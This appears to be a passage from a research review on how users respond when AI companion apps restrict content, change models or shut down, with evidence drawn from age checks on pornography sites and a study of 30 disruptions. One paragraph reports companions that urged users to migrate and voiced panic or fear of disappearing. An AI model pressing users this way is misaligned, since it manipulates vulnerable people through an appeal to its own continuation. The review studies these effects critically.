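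The language model flagged 86,551 posts, 84% of them from the Character.AI forum. These include posts about glitches, updates and break-ups that users chose, so the total is not a count of departures. The model also flagged irrelevant posts, which made up 27 of the 68 it flagged in a test on 500 posts.

Many users wrote as if the platform were a third party in their relationship with the companion. One said, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid", a dedicated companion app. Another discussed transferring the "essence" of a chatbot's personality after reviewing their whole chat history together. When such users encountered a filter or a new model, they tended to think the companion was intact but trapped, and looked for ways to rescue it.

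A small minority saw the companion and the model as the same thing, so for them copying text to another model would not bring the companion back. A user with an "AI family" on GPT-4o reasoned that GPT-5 versions of its members would have all the memories but would not be the same beings. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees regarded the basic Claude model itself as her companion.

These beliefs help explain why the same restriction leads one person to switch apps and leaves another grieving. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that porting a companion can trap users in repeated attempts to repair a loss. One person kept loading archives of old conversations into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described the cycle as an addiction. Users who had ended a relationship themselves expressed a greater sense of closure.

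One weakness of that comparison is that people who choose to leave are probably more ready to do so than people whose companion changes overnight, so they might have coped better anyway. People whose port worked also have less reason to ask for help on Reddit. The paper is also inconsistent about which users get stuck making repeated attempts at a fix. In the text, people who saw the loss as final tended towards acceptance, but the summary table lists repeated attempts as a common response in all seven patterns, including the one where users saw the loss as permanent. Porting clearly prolongs some users' distress, but nobody has followed a group of people who ported and a similar group who did not.

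### The closure of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate closed at the end of September 2023, after a change of ownership and apparently for business reasons. Users had about a week's notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that the company gave them no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export their chats.

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the shutdown online. She got ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, and posted a request for participants. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered her open-ended questions about the loss, their decisions and how they were coping.

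Most users in Banks's study described losing their companion as a death, either literal or metaphorical. Most also coped by saving the companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform, and they often planned for the end with the companion. They knew the chatbot was not a person but, in Banks's summary, considered their feelings about the connection real.

The study is unusually valuable because Banks collected many of the answers while events were unfolding, when participants' memories had had little time to change. But the 58 participants were volunteers, and the most attached users were probably the most likely to volunteer, so what was true of most participants may not be true of most Soulmate users. The survey also ended too soon to show whether the recreated companions lasted.

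Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* retells two users' stories from interviews by Insider. Mike Hepp saved his companion Sam's answers to a set of questions and used them to recreate her on Kindroid, where users write a backstory for the character. In his, a hurricane had destroyed the developers' offices and he had gone looking for her. He felt that she had "picked up where we left off". Hilary Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him elsewhere. The chatbot told her not to, and she held a mourning ritual instead.

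Several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, said their companions encouraged them to move from ChatGPT, and some described messages expressing panic or a fear of disappearing. A language model's replies depend on cues in the conversation, so a frightened user may well get replies that sound fearful. Such messages could still push someone into a move they would otherwise have considered for longer.

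### Sexual restrictions, shutdowns and new models

The causes of these moves are easy to mix up, because one person could move several times for different reasons.

| Move | What prompted it | Sexual restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Replika to Soulmate, 2023 | Luka's removal of erotic role-play | Yes |
| Soulmate to Kindroid, Paradot or Chai, 2023 | Shutdown of the app | No |
| ChatGPT to Grok, Claude, Gemini, Le Chat or a local model, 2025 | Model updates and new guardrails | In part |
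| Doubao to Maoxiang, 2026 | Chinese rules on emotional dependence | No |

The move from Replika to Soulmate is the clearest case of users changing apps because of a sexual restriction. Al-Sibai reports that many Soulmate users had left Replika after it suspended erotic role-play, and that some stayed on Soulmate even after Replika restored the feature.

Soulmate had only a few thousand active users when it closed. If it had 5,000 and all of them came from Replika, they would equal 2% of the 250,000 paying subscribers that Replika reported in March 2023. Replika may have lost more users than that, since other people went elsewhere, gave up companions altogether, or left for Soulmate and came back before September. But Soulmate's size suggests that this well-known migration involved thousands of people, not hundreds of thousands. Some people who left Replika may also have stayed with its maker,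 Luka, which launched a spin-off app for sexual content in 2023.

In China, ByteDance organised the move for its users. New rules banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships" took effect on 15 July 2026, and two large general assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew their companion features. Qwen's disappeared at once, while Doubao gave users three months to transfer their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them permanently. An official transfer saves users a lot of copying, but Sixth Tone reports that the two apps' servers are not connected and that users doubted whether the transferred characters would be the ones they knew.

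### The destinations and their size

Janitor AI is a site where users create characters and chat with them, often sexually. According to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023), users could discuss almost anything there except content involving minors, hate speech and a few other subjects. The site opened on 1 June 2023, and its founder, Jan Zoltkowski, said it reached 1 million users in 17 days and about 3 million by September.

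Those figures come from the founder and probably count everyone who ever signed up, in which case they can't show whether users left. They are also poor evidence of migration from Replika, because Janitor AI opened more than two months after Replika had restored erotic role-play for its existing users. Semafor attributes the site's sudden popularity to TikTok videos and Reddit posts, and many of its users may never have had a companion on a filtered app.

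xAI's companions brought sexual chat into an app from a major AI company in July 2025. The journalist Casey Newton tested one of them, Ani, and found it "more than willing" to describe virtual sex. 9to5Mac pointed out that the Grok app carried a 12+ rating in Apple's store at the time. That rating gave parents no sign that the app offered sexual chat. xAI may have changed its rules since then. The number of people who use Grok would not show how many use Ani.

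Dependable information on SpicyChat, Chai and Kindroid is scarcer, particularly on how they check ages and how many people use them. SpicyChat is known for sexual role-play, and users looking to replace Soulmate suggested Chai and Kindroid, but their recommendations don't establish the apps' current rules. Diverting Hate's *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, which tested Kindroid among other apps, complains that such companions are available to young men without age verification. Diverting Hate is a campaigning non-profit, and its complaint is about companion apps in general, so it doesn't show how Kindroid checks ages at sign-up.

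Chub, a smaller service with looser rules than the mainstream apps, charged at least $5 a month for its chatbots, and its founder told Fortune that it was earning more than $1 million a year. Revenue of exactly $1 million would mean at most about 16,700 subscribers paying for a full year. This rough estimate again relies on a founder's figure, and it excludes people who used the site for free.

No public data on traffic over time appears to link any of these destinations to a restriction on another app. The only evidence that users moved to them is reports from individuals, and the evidence of their size comes mostly from their operators. This is enough to show that less restricted apps attract some of the users who leave other apps, but not that a filter or an age check sends most of those users there.

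### Control by app stores and model suppliers

A companion app with few rules of its own is still subject to app-store rules. Apple's guidelines forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material" in its App Store. SpicyChat's app disappeared from the store and later stopped working even for people who had installed it. Do and colleagues attribute this to app-store policies. The companions remained available on SpicyChat's website, so users mainly lost the convenience of an app. Talkie, another companion service, also disappeared from Apple's store.

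Apple does not treat every case alike. Ani was available in an app rated 12+ despite the guideline. In 2026, after Grok users had generated millions of sexualised images, Apple warned xAI to fix the problem or risk removal, according to the technology site iGeeksBlog. Apple removed the apps of the chatbot maker Ex-Human, which sued in April 2026 over what it called arbitrary enforcement. But AppleInsider reports that Apple cited "dishonest or fraudulent activity" in its notice to Ex-Human, so the removal may have had little to do with sexual content. These cases suggest that small developers are at greater risk of removal than large ones, but they do not prove that Apple favours large developers.

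Losing a model supplier is more serious, because without a model the companion can't reply at all. Janitor AI originally ran on OpenAI's models. In July 2023, OpenAI sent it a cease-and-desist letter over sexual content and cut off its access. Users who had chosen a permissive site were now affected by the policy of a company they may not have known was involved. The character descriptions remained, but many users wrote about the loss as they would about a partner, and one viral post read "I MISS MY HUSBANDS". Others paid OpenAI for access themselves, which made them directly subject to its rules, and OpenAI disabled some of their accounts.

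Zoltkowski responded by building a model from an open-source one. In an opinion piece for The Information, *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots*, he wrote that OpenAI's ban "quietly disappeared" a few months later. That is his account alone, but it shows how little notice users might get when a ban starts or ends. Chub did the same in July 2023, building its chat service on Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. A supplier cannot easily switch off a copy that someone else is running, which protects companions from sudden removal but leaves any safeguards up to whoever runs the copy.

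The apps that users move to also make disruptive changes of their own. Chai tested showing users only the last 14 days of their chats, and it introduced usage limits that some users discovered only when they reached them. Users objected to the 14-day limit because they returned to old conversations to relive or continue them. Hiding older chats also makes it harder to move again, because users cannot copy chats they cannot see.

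### Safeguards, privacy and crisis support

The evidence is too thin to show that people who leave a filtered app generally end up somewhere more dangerous. The apps they left also had serious faults, such as Replika's reliance on self-declared ages. Diverting Hate tested Character.AI alongside Kindroid and CrushOn.AI, a less restricted service, and criticised companion apps in general for offering a partner who never refuses. A sexual content filter does not fix that, because a character can be endlessly compliant without saying anything explicit.

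Less restricted services differ in how they moderate content. The Janitor AI users who spoke to Semafor praised its active moderation and said that some alternatives were full of unsavoury content, including sexual characters designed to resemble underage girls. An adult moving a companion may not be able to tell a reasonably well-run site from a very bad one before signing up.

Privacy is a clearer concern, because after porting, two companies hold the user's most intimate conversations unless the user deletes the original. A well-made memory file could be more revealing than the raw chats, since it gathers the important facts about a person's life into a few pages. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers had found potential security weaknesses in romantic chatbot apps, and that one app advertised help with mental health but disclaimed this in its small print.

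Someone who leaves an app to avoid uploading an ID does not necessarily gain any privacy by moving to another. In 2023, Janitor AI's website gave no information about the company behind it, and its managers used pseudonyms. Zoltkowski said that users' conversations were a key ingredient of his new model and that he had personally picked out the best exchanges. Character.AI has trained its models on users' chats too.

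Crisis support is the hardest safeguard to compare. Common Sense Media has tested how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in crisis, but there appears to be no comparable public test of SpicyChat, Janitor AI, Chai or Kindroid. A companion that runs on the user's own computer is the most private option, but there is no company to notice a crisis, so a suicidal user would get only whatever help the model's replies contained.

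## Age checks on pornography sites as a test of displacement

Nobody has measured how many users a filter or an age check moves from one companion app to another, but researchers have measured something close to this for pornography sites. Lawmakers introduced age checks for these sites on known dates, in some places and not others, and some large sites ignored them. Researchers can therefore estimate displacement, meaning use that a restriction pushes elsewhere instead of ending.

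### The US state laws and the British duty

Louisiana's law, the first of its kind in the US, took effect on 1 January 2023. It requires websites whose content is more than a third pornographic to check visitors' ages against a government ID or through a commercial service. Sites that don't comply risk fines of up to $5,000 a day. By January 2026, 25 states had age-verification laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). They included Texas, whose law the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

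The one-third threshold keeps these laws from applying to social media, where pornography is a small part of the content. The threshold would be hard to apply to a companion app. An official can count the videos on a pornography site, but a companion app writes its text on request in private conversations, and the sexual share of that text could be under one-third one month and over it the next.

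Britain's Online Safety Act has no such threshold. Its age-check duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and in July 2025 for sites that host users' uploads. The checks must be "highly effective". Lueks and colleagues explain that asking visitors to declare that they are over 18 does not count. But the Act's definition of pornographic content excludes content that consists only of text, so text-only erotic role-play doesn't trigger this duty, although explicit pictures from a companion might.

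Sites responded differently to the US laws. Pornhub, the largest, blocked all visitors, including adults, in most of the states with these laws. XVideos and XNXX, which have a Czech owner, kept operating without checks. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check services in use on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, but compliance was low among sites that describe themselves as mainly adult.

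### Searches after the US laws

To see how people reacted to the laws, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, tracked four Google search terms in each state from January 2022 to October 2024. One term was "VPN" (virtual private network), a service that hides a user's location. For states with laws, they estimated what searches would have been without them, using each state's earlier pattern and the trends in states without a law. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

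| Search term | Change over the three months after a law took effect |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (checked ages or blocked access) | −51% |
| XVideos (did neither) | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

The first two changes are similar in percentage terms, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so XVideos gained only about a third as many as Pornhub lost. If Pornhub had 300 searches and XVideos had 100, Pornhub would lose 153 and XVideos would gain 48. The two sites have only about 40% of the market, so other sites may have picked up some of the remaining searches.

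Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis in 800 ways for each term. The direction of the result stayed the same in at least 98% of these analyses for the two sites and in 81% for VPNs. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same main figures.

Louisiana is the closest parallel to an age gate on a companion app. Pornhub stayed open there to adults who passed a check, and the state's system shared little with the site beyond the fact that a visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the average of 34 across all states with laws. Searches for VPNs rose briefly. Evidence from one state is limited, but it suggests that a fairly private check can deter people about as much as a complete block.

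Search data cannot show how many people any of this involved. Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches each week, not the number of searches, and scales the results so that the highest weekly share is 100. Ten searches count the same whether they come from one person or ten, and someone who uses a bookmark doesn't appear in the data.

The data also don't include ages, so a fall in searches could come from adults who refuse to show an ID, the teenagers the law was meant to stop, or both. Location is unreliable too, because a search made through a VPN may be counted in the wrong state. A search for "VPN" doesn't show that the person went on to use one.

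### What people did on their devices

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by following devices. The analytics company Comscore rewards people for installing software that records which websites they visit and for how long. It also knows roughly where they live, so a VPN doesn't hide a visit or move it to another state. The researchers had records from about 555,000 computers and mobile devices. They compared devices in 15 states, from 16 weeks before Pornhub's block to eight weeks after it, with devices in states that had no block or did not have one yet. (For Louisiana they used the date of the law.)

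In the second month, time on Pornhub was down by 54%. Time on XVideos was up by 33% and on XNXX by 20%, and total time on adult sites was down by 8%. For the 25 largest sites, the researchers worked out what happened to each 100 hours of earlier use:

| What happened to the time | Hours, of 100 | Share of time on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that added no restriction | about 50 | |
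| Stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | about 30 | 59% |
| Moved to unrestricted sites | about 10 | 21% |
| Stopped | about 10 | 21% |

Moving to another site was therefore much less common than finding a way to stay on the same one, and about as much use stopped as moved elsewhere. Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, which counts against the fear that restrictions mainly drive people to such sites, at least in the first two months.

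Comscore did not record whether a device was using a VPN, so the researchers inferred the VPN share by attributing the time that remained on restricted sites to VPNs. Some of that time could have come from adults who passed an age check on a site that offered one. The figures count hours rather than people, so ten hours could come from a single heavy user. The software also missed private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones.

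### Britain after July 2025

In Britain, the biggest pornography sites introduced age checks instead of leaving. By June 2026, all of the ten most popular sites had checks, as did 64 of the top 100, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Another ten blocked British visitors. Ofcom had also fined seven providers, one of them £1.35 million.

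Many people did complete an age check. A sample of 32 pornography, dating and social media services carried out 69 million checks between July and December 2025. On the pornography sites, an average of 65% of users who completed a check were found to be 18 or over. The rest included some adults, because an adult who looks young can fail a face scan and need a second check.

Pornhub nevertheless reported a 77% fall in UK visitors, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites in general fell by almost a third over three months. Pornhub's much larger loss is consistent with some of its visitors moving elsewhere. Both figures probably exaggerate the decline, because a British visitor using a VPN appears to be in another country. Ofcom estimated that daily VPN use for all purposes reached 1.5 million people in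 July and later settled at around one million.

Ofcom also compared traffic estimates for 58 sites between April 2025 and January 2026. Visits to sites with checks fell sharply. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one rose from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000, but average traffic across the 17 stayed broadly level. So most of the lost visits did not move to these sites. They may have gone to some of the thousands of sites outside the sample, continued through VPNs, or stopped. Ofcom had no comparison group without the law, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the American device study.

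Pornhub's owner, Aylo, claims that its lost visitors are "just going to other websites", according to Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?* Aylo has an interest in that explanation because it wants regulators to pursue its competitors. In the American panel, only about half of the time that users stopped spending on restricted sites went to other websites.

### What the studies show about minors

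The laws are meant to protect minors, but Comscore's panel contains only adults, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of how minors responded. Users aged 18 to 24 cut their total time less than those aged 25 to 44 did, which suggests that teenagers might also keep viewing pornography. But total time fell more on computers in households with children than on those in other households. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

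For *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026), Ofcom used software to track the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days, with the consent of the children and their parents. Eight per cent opened at least one pornography site. Half of these children opened only sites with age checks, while the other half reached at least one site without a check. Most visits (87%) lasted less than 30 seconds, so many children probably saw a request to prove their age and nothing more.

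Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of the study, so it can't say whether these figures have fallen. But five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub dropped from 122 to 8 after it introduced checks, but four of the five visited more sites than before. A 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub tried 25 sites and spent 25 minutes on one without a check. This is good evidence that displacement happens, because the study followed the same children before and after the checks, but five children are too few to show how common it is.

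Averages can also hide the children most at risk. One child accounted for more than half of the panel's total time on pornography sites, and spent all of that time on sites without age checks. Ofcom left this child out of most of its statistics.

### What carries over to companion apps

As with pornography sites, restrictions on companion apps will probably lead some people to move to a large, familiar rival and some use to stop. The proportions are much less likely to be the same, because people lose more by leaving a companion than by leaving a pornography site.

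Visitors to a pornography site can switch easily because other sites have thousands of similar videos, and they may not have an account to leave behind. Companion users can have months or years of shared history with a chatbot, and moving the companion to another app may not preserve its personality. This could keep them on a restricted app when they would have left a video site within minutes, and could make moving more painful for those who do leave. A low departure rate would therefore be poor evidence that a restriction did little harm, since some people may stay with a diminished companion because losing it would be worse.

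A paid subscription may also delay a move. Someone with ten months left on an annual plan has a reason to wait, so an eight-week study could miss many departures.

Migration from a companion app that restricts everyone could be higher than the pornography figures suggest, even if shared history holds some people back, because a VPN would not get around the restriction. VPNs probably accounted for most of the continued use of restricted pornography sites in the American panel, because those sites blocked users by location. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide, so users could not get it back by appearing to be somewhere else. If the 30 hours in the VPN row had split evenly between moving and stopping, as the other 20 did, 25 hours would have moved instead of 10.

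Moves between companion apps may also be harder to detect. Someone who already uses two services can shift most of their conversations to one without closing an account, so a count of active users would not show the change.

### The records that would settle it

A companion chatbot company could test whether a shared history with a companion makes users less likely to leave. It would need weekly records for each adult user, with names removed, from a few months before a restriction until more than a year after it, so that every annual subscription had come up for renewal. The records would need to show messages sent, cancellations, chat exports, returns to the service, and how long each person had used their main companion.

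The company could then compare users who had two years of history with users who had two weeks, matching them on how often they had used the restricted feature. Long-standing users probably leave less often at any time, so the comparison should use the rise in each group's departure rate after the restriction. A smaller rise among long-standing users would suggest that having a history makes people less likely to leave.

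The company would also need data on similar users whom the restriction did not affect, to rule out a price rise or a new model as the cause. New York's chatbot law could make this comparison possible from 1 January 2027, if an app introduces age checks there but not in other states.

A company's records stop when a user leaves, so the company can't tell whether that person switched to another companion chatbot or stopped using them. Researchers could tell from a panel like Comscore's if it recorded apps as well as websites. Studying minors would require a separate panel with parental consent, like Ofcom's, because a company's records would count any minor who passed the age check as an adult.

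None of these records would measure distress. To measure it, researchers would have to question the same people before the restriction and several months after it. They should include those who stayed, because some may have done so only to avoid losing the companion.

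## Thirty disruptions to AI companions compared

Researchers don't have surveys of the same users before and after a restriction, so they have to look for distress in what people post. Do and colleagues looked for it across many disruptions, so they could compare a new filter with a shutdown or a change of model.

### How the researchers found the events

The researchers counted an event as a disruption if the platform caused it, it affected people who already had a companion, and an official announcement or news report documented it. They also required evidence that users reacted badly, except where users lost their companion completely.

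The researchers began with 152 Google Play apps that people could use for companionship and kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. For each, they searched Google and Google News for the app's name with words such as "update", "ban" and "shut down". Closed apps disappear from the store, so they also searched for AI companion and therapy services that had shut down. They ended up with 30 events on 19 platforms from February 2023 to May 2026. Three were general assistants (ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi), and the other 16 were dedicated companion systems, including three mental health chatbots and a robot.

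The 30 events would not include a filter that users accepted without complaint, so they are useful for comparing contested changes but can't show how often restrictions cause trouble.

### Six types of change and three kinds of reason

| What changed | Events | Safety or regulation | Commercial | Technical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion, model or whole service disappeared | 11 | 5 | 6 | 1 | Soulmate's closure |
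| Users could chat less, or keep less of their chats | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Chai's 14-day limit on visible chats |
| The platform narrowed what users and companions could say | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Character.AI's limits on romance for teenagers |
| The underlying model changed | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 |
| One way of reaching the companion ended | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Removal of SpicyChat's iPhone app |
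| A feature disappeared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Replika's removal of erotic role-play |
| **All events** | **30** | **15** | **11** | **5** | |

(One event had two reasons, so the reasons add up to 31.)

Half of the events had a safety or regulatory reason, but not all of these were attempts to protect users. The category includes the copyright claims that led Character.AI to delete some characters, and the OpenAI terms under which Janitor AI lost its model. The researchers also relied on reasons that companies gave or journalists reported, and a company may prefer to cite safety rather than cost.

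Replika's removal of erotic role-play is in its own category because Luka withdrew a distinct feature, whereas a stricter filter keeps the feature but limits what people can do with it. Users might not notice the difference if their companions suddenly refuse them.

### Why a narrower companion counted as a broken relationship

The researchers rated each event high or low for "relational discontinuity", meaning the change removed or heavily restricted something users relied on to keep the relationship going. All 11 disappearances were rated high, as were all five restrictions on what users and companions could say, even though the app and companion remained available after those restrictions.

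The ratings take into account that users may keep access to an app but be unable to continue a relationship there. A ban on romance doesn't affect someone who only chats with a companion about films, but it may remove most of what another user valued. Chang and colleagues quote a user who had recently had sexual scenes with a companion and then found that even a kiss on the neck was impossible. Losing SpicyChat's iPhone app was rated low because the same companion remained available on the website.

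There are only two ratings, so a new filter can get the same high rating as a shutdown even if it hurts people less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that Replika users showed stronger signs of loss after the removal of erotic role-play than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5, yet both events are rated high. The result of five out of five also does not apply to every filter, because a filter that blocked something nobody cared about would probably not have caused enough complaints for the researchers to include it.

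The rating also doesn't always reflect a change of personality. Do and colleagues rated PipSqueak 2 low because users could still do the same things with their characters, although many complained that the characters had changed. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people expected to mourn a companion that turned cold.

### The four risk factors and Replika's score

The four risk factors are relational discontinuity, vulnerable users, poor notice, and a lack of help with the transition. The researchers kept only factors that a company could assess before making a change. Two of them rated every event independently and mostly agreed, with Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

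| Risk factor | Events rated high, of 30 | Replika in February 2023 | Reason for Replika's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of something that supported the relationship | 22 | High | Users lost erotic role-play |
| Vulnerable users | 9 | Low | The change affected users in general |
| Poor notice | 20 | High | Luka gave no warning |
| No help with the transition | 22 | High | Luka offered nothing that qualified |

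Replika's low rating for vulnerability is debatable, because Luka had advertised the app as a way to calm anxiety. The researchers gave a high rating only when they could identify a vulnerable group independently of how people reacted, such as the young children who used Moxie, a companion robot, or the teenagers affected by Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat. If they had judged vulnerability by users' distress after an event, they could not then have used vulnerability to explain that distress. The rule is sound, but it leaves out lonely adults on a general companion app.

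Users of mental health chatbots also count as vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence DIsContinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares the abrupt end of such a service to abandonment by a therapist. The comparison is plausible, but it is an analogy and does not measure harm.

Help with the transition could mean a chat export, a refund, access to an older model or a farewell conversation, but not an apology. Luka restored the old version of Replika for existing users seven weeks later, but that presumably came too late to change the rating. An interviewee in Sixth Tone's report on Doubao wanted similar help, including ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere.

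Companies gave adequate notice before 5 of the 11 disappearances but before none of the 5 restrictions on what companions could say. They may have seen a filter as routine maintenance and not considered that some users would want to prepare for it.

### How the model separates a jump from a trend

Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to analyse. The researchers collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 forums about the affected platforms, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it began. They used software to flag posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness, and calculated the daily share of posts expressing each. Two other scores measured how intense grief-related language was ("activation") and how positive or negative it was ("valence").

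The 90 earlier days show what was normal for each forum. But mood online can also change because of the news or the season, so the researchers added three comparison forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. For one event, their main equation can be written as:

expected level on day t = α₁ + α₂ + βt + λ·x(t) + D(t) × (θ + ψt)

Here α₁ is the platform's usual level and α₂ is an adjustment for the particular event. The term βt continues the trend from before the disruption, and λ·x(t) adjusts for what was happening in the comparison forums. D(t) is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it starts, so the last part has no effect until then.

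The level change, θ, is the jump on the first day. The slope change, ψ, is how much faster the measure rises or falls each day afterwards than before. As an invented example, suppose a distress score would have stayed at 10 without the disruption. If θ is 3 and ψ is −0.2, the score would jump to 13, fall to 11 by day 10, and return to 10 on day 15.

The researchers estimated all 19 events together and let θ and ψ vary with the four risk factors. Each factor's estimate compares events rated high on that factor with events rated low, holding the other three constant.

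### Average changes after a disruption

The table shows the immediate change for an event with an average risk profile. If the model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. For all measures except grief, the paper's coefficients are converted here into percentage changes in odds.

| Measure | Immediate change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
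| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Grief intensity | +0.065 points | −0.038 to +0.164 |
| Depression | No clear change | |
| Loneliness | No clear change | |
| Positive or negative tone of grief | No clear change | |

These changes are modest. If 10% of posts had expressed anxiety beforehand (an invented figure), a 10.1% increase in odds would raise that to about 10.9%. The intervals for suicidal expression and grief intensity include zero, so the evidence for those increases is weaker. Do and colleagues still report them because their rule for selecting results does not require an interval to exclude zero. The rule instead limits the expected share of selected results with the wrong direction to about 5%.

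Stress was the only measure whose slope clearly changed on average. The odds of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend (interval −1.0% to +0.2%). At that rate, the initial increase would disappear after about 15 days, just beyond the period the data cover.

### Which risk factors predicted worse responses

Two of the four factors predicted a worse immediate response. The next table compares events rated high on each with events rated low. It again shows changes in odds for every measure except grief.

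| Measure | Loss of something that supported the relationship | No help with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +45.6% (+10.2% to +90.9%) | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | +35.2% (+2.7% to +77.4%) | +49.2% (+7.2% to +108%) |
| Stress | +12.3% (−1.3% to +28.0%) | No clear difference |
| Depression | +9.7% (−0.6% to +20.5%) | +7.7% (−3.2% to +19.2%) |
| Anxiety | No clear difference | No clear difference |
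| Grief intensity | +0.168 (−0.054 to +0.400) | No clear difference |
| Tone of grief (higher is more positive) | +0.185 (−0.082 to +0.441) | −0.213 (−0.527 to +0.067) |

The results for suicidal expression and loneliness, whose intervals exclude zero, are the best supported. Even these are imprecise, since the extra loneliness when users got no help could be anywhere from 7% to 108%. Oddly, grief had a more positive tone after the loss of something important. Users may have been writing fondly about what they had lost, as some Replika users did in 2023.

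Some of these differences faded quickly. The extra loneliness among users who got no help shrank by about 3.8% a day, which would eliminate it in around ten days. Help may therefore matter most if it is available when the change happens.

Poor notice made no clear difference to the odds of depressive language on the first day. After that, the odds rose by an estimated extra 1.4% a day (−0.2% to +3.2%), or about 15% over ten days.

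The researchers found no clear difference for vulnerable users on any measure. This is weak evidence that such users cope as well as others, because few events were rated high for vulnerability and the posts came from whole forums, not just from vulnerable users. Some vulnerable users may also be missing from the posts. For example, a seven-year-old who lost a Moxie robot is unlikely to have written about it on Reddit.

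### An experiment on advance warning

*No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested advance warning with 26 people who interacted with an AI companion in an immersive setting. Some were told beforehand that the companion would end, while others got no warning.

People who were warned felt less loss (p = 0.011), and the clearest difference was in sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that other variables in the analysis did not explain (partial η² = 0.252). It also seemed to help more among people with a stronger bond to the companion, whose feelings of loss were 1.55 standard deviations lower with a warning, compared with 0.81 for the others. Kim and colleagues found no commercial downside to giving notice.

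The researchers assigned the warning, so this is better evidence of cause than Reddit posts. But 26 people is a very small sample, and splitting it by strength of attachment leaves a handful in each group. The true effects could be much smaller than those measured. Participants were also losing a companion from an experiment, which is very different from losing one after several years.

The Reddit analysis gives less support to advance warning, but it is not well suited to testing it. Do and colleagues recorded notice only as adequate or inadequate, and they counted Soulmate's one week as adequate. They also used a single starting date for each event. If users became upset when a company announced a closure, some of their distress would fall in the "before" period and make the later jump look smaller. That should have made notice look more helpful than it was, yet the analysis found no immediate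 benefit. Giving notice is probably worthwhile because it takes little effort and gives people time to save their chats, but it is unlikely to prevent most of the distress.

### What the language classifiers can detect

The software that flagged distress works by detecting patterns of words. Earlier researchers had trained it on forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, and it was about 90% accurate on similar posts not used in training. It can still produce many false alarms when suicidal posts are rare. In a hypothetical example where 1% of posts are truly suicidal and the software correctly classifies 90% of both suicidal and other posts, about 11 of every 12 flagged posts would be false alarms.

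Mistakes are a greater problem if they increase on the day of a disruption, because a steady rate would not by itself create a jump. They might increase because someone who writes that a company "killed" their companion may use words common on a suicide forum without being suicidal.

Some evidence suggests that such software detects real distress. In *Social Media Discussions Predict Mental Health Consultations on College Campuses*, Saha, Yousuf and colleagues (2022) used similar classifiers on 66,020 Reddit posts from one US university's forum. Adding the results to a forecast of monthly mental health consultations reduced its error by 41%. Signs of stress, depression and anxiety rose and fell with consultations, but signs of suicidal thoughts did not. The software flagged 42% of posts for stress and 14% for suicidal thoughts, rates that are hard to believe for a general student forum. This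 makes the most alarming result in *Disrupted Companionship*, on suicidal expression, one of the hardest to interpret.

Software trained on one kind of post may also work badly on another. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four newer models on one collection of mental health posts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores of three models fell from about 0.98 to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments. The best of the three had some earlier training on data that overlapped with the Reddit test. The fourth model had trained on the source of the Reddit data, so its result is not a fair test. Part of the drop may come from the test, which treated labels such as "anger" as signs of stress. Do and colleagues used different software, so these results are a reason for caution and not an estimate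 of their error.

### Changes in who posts

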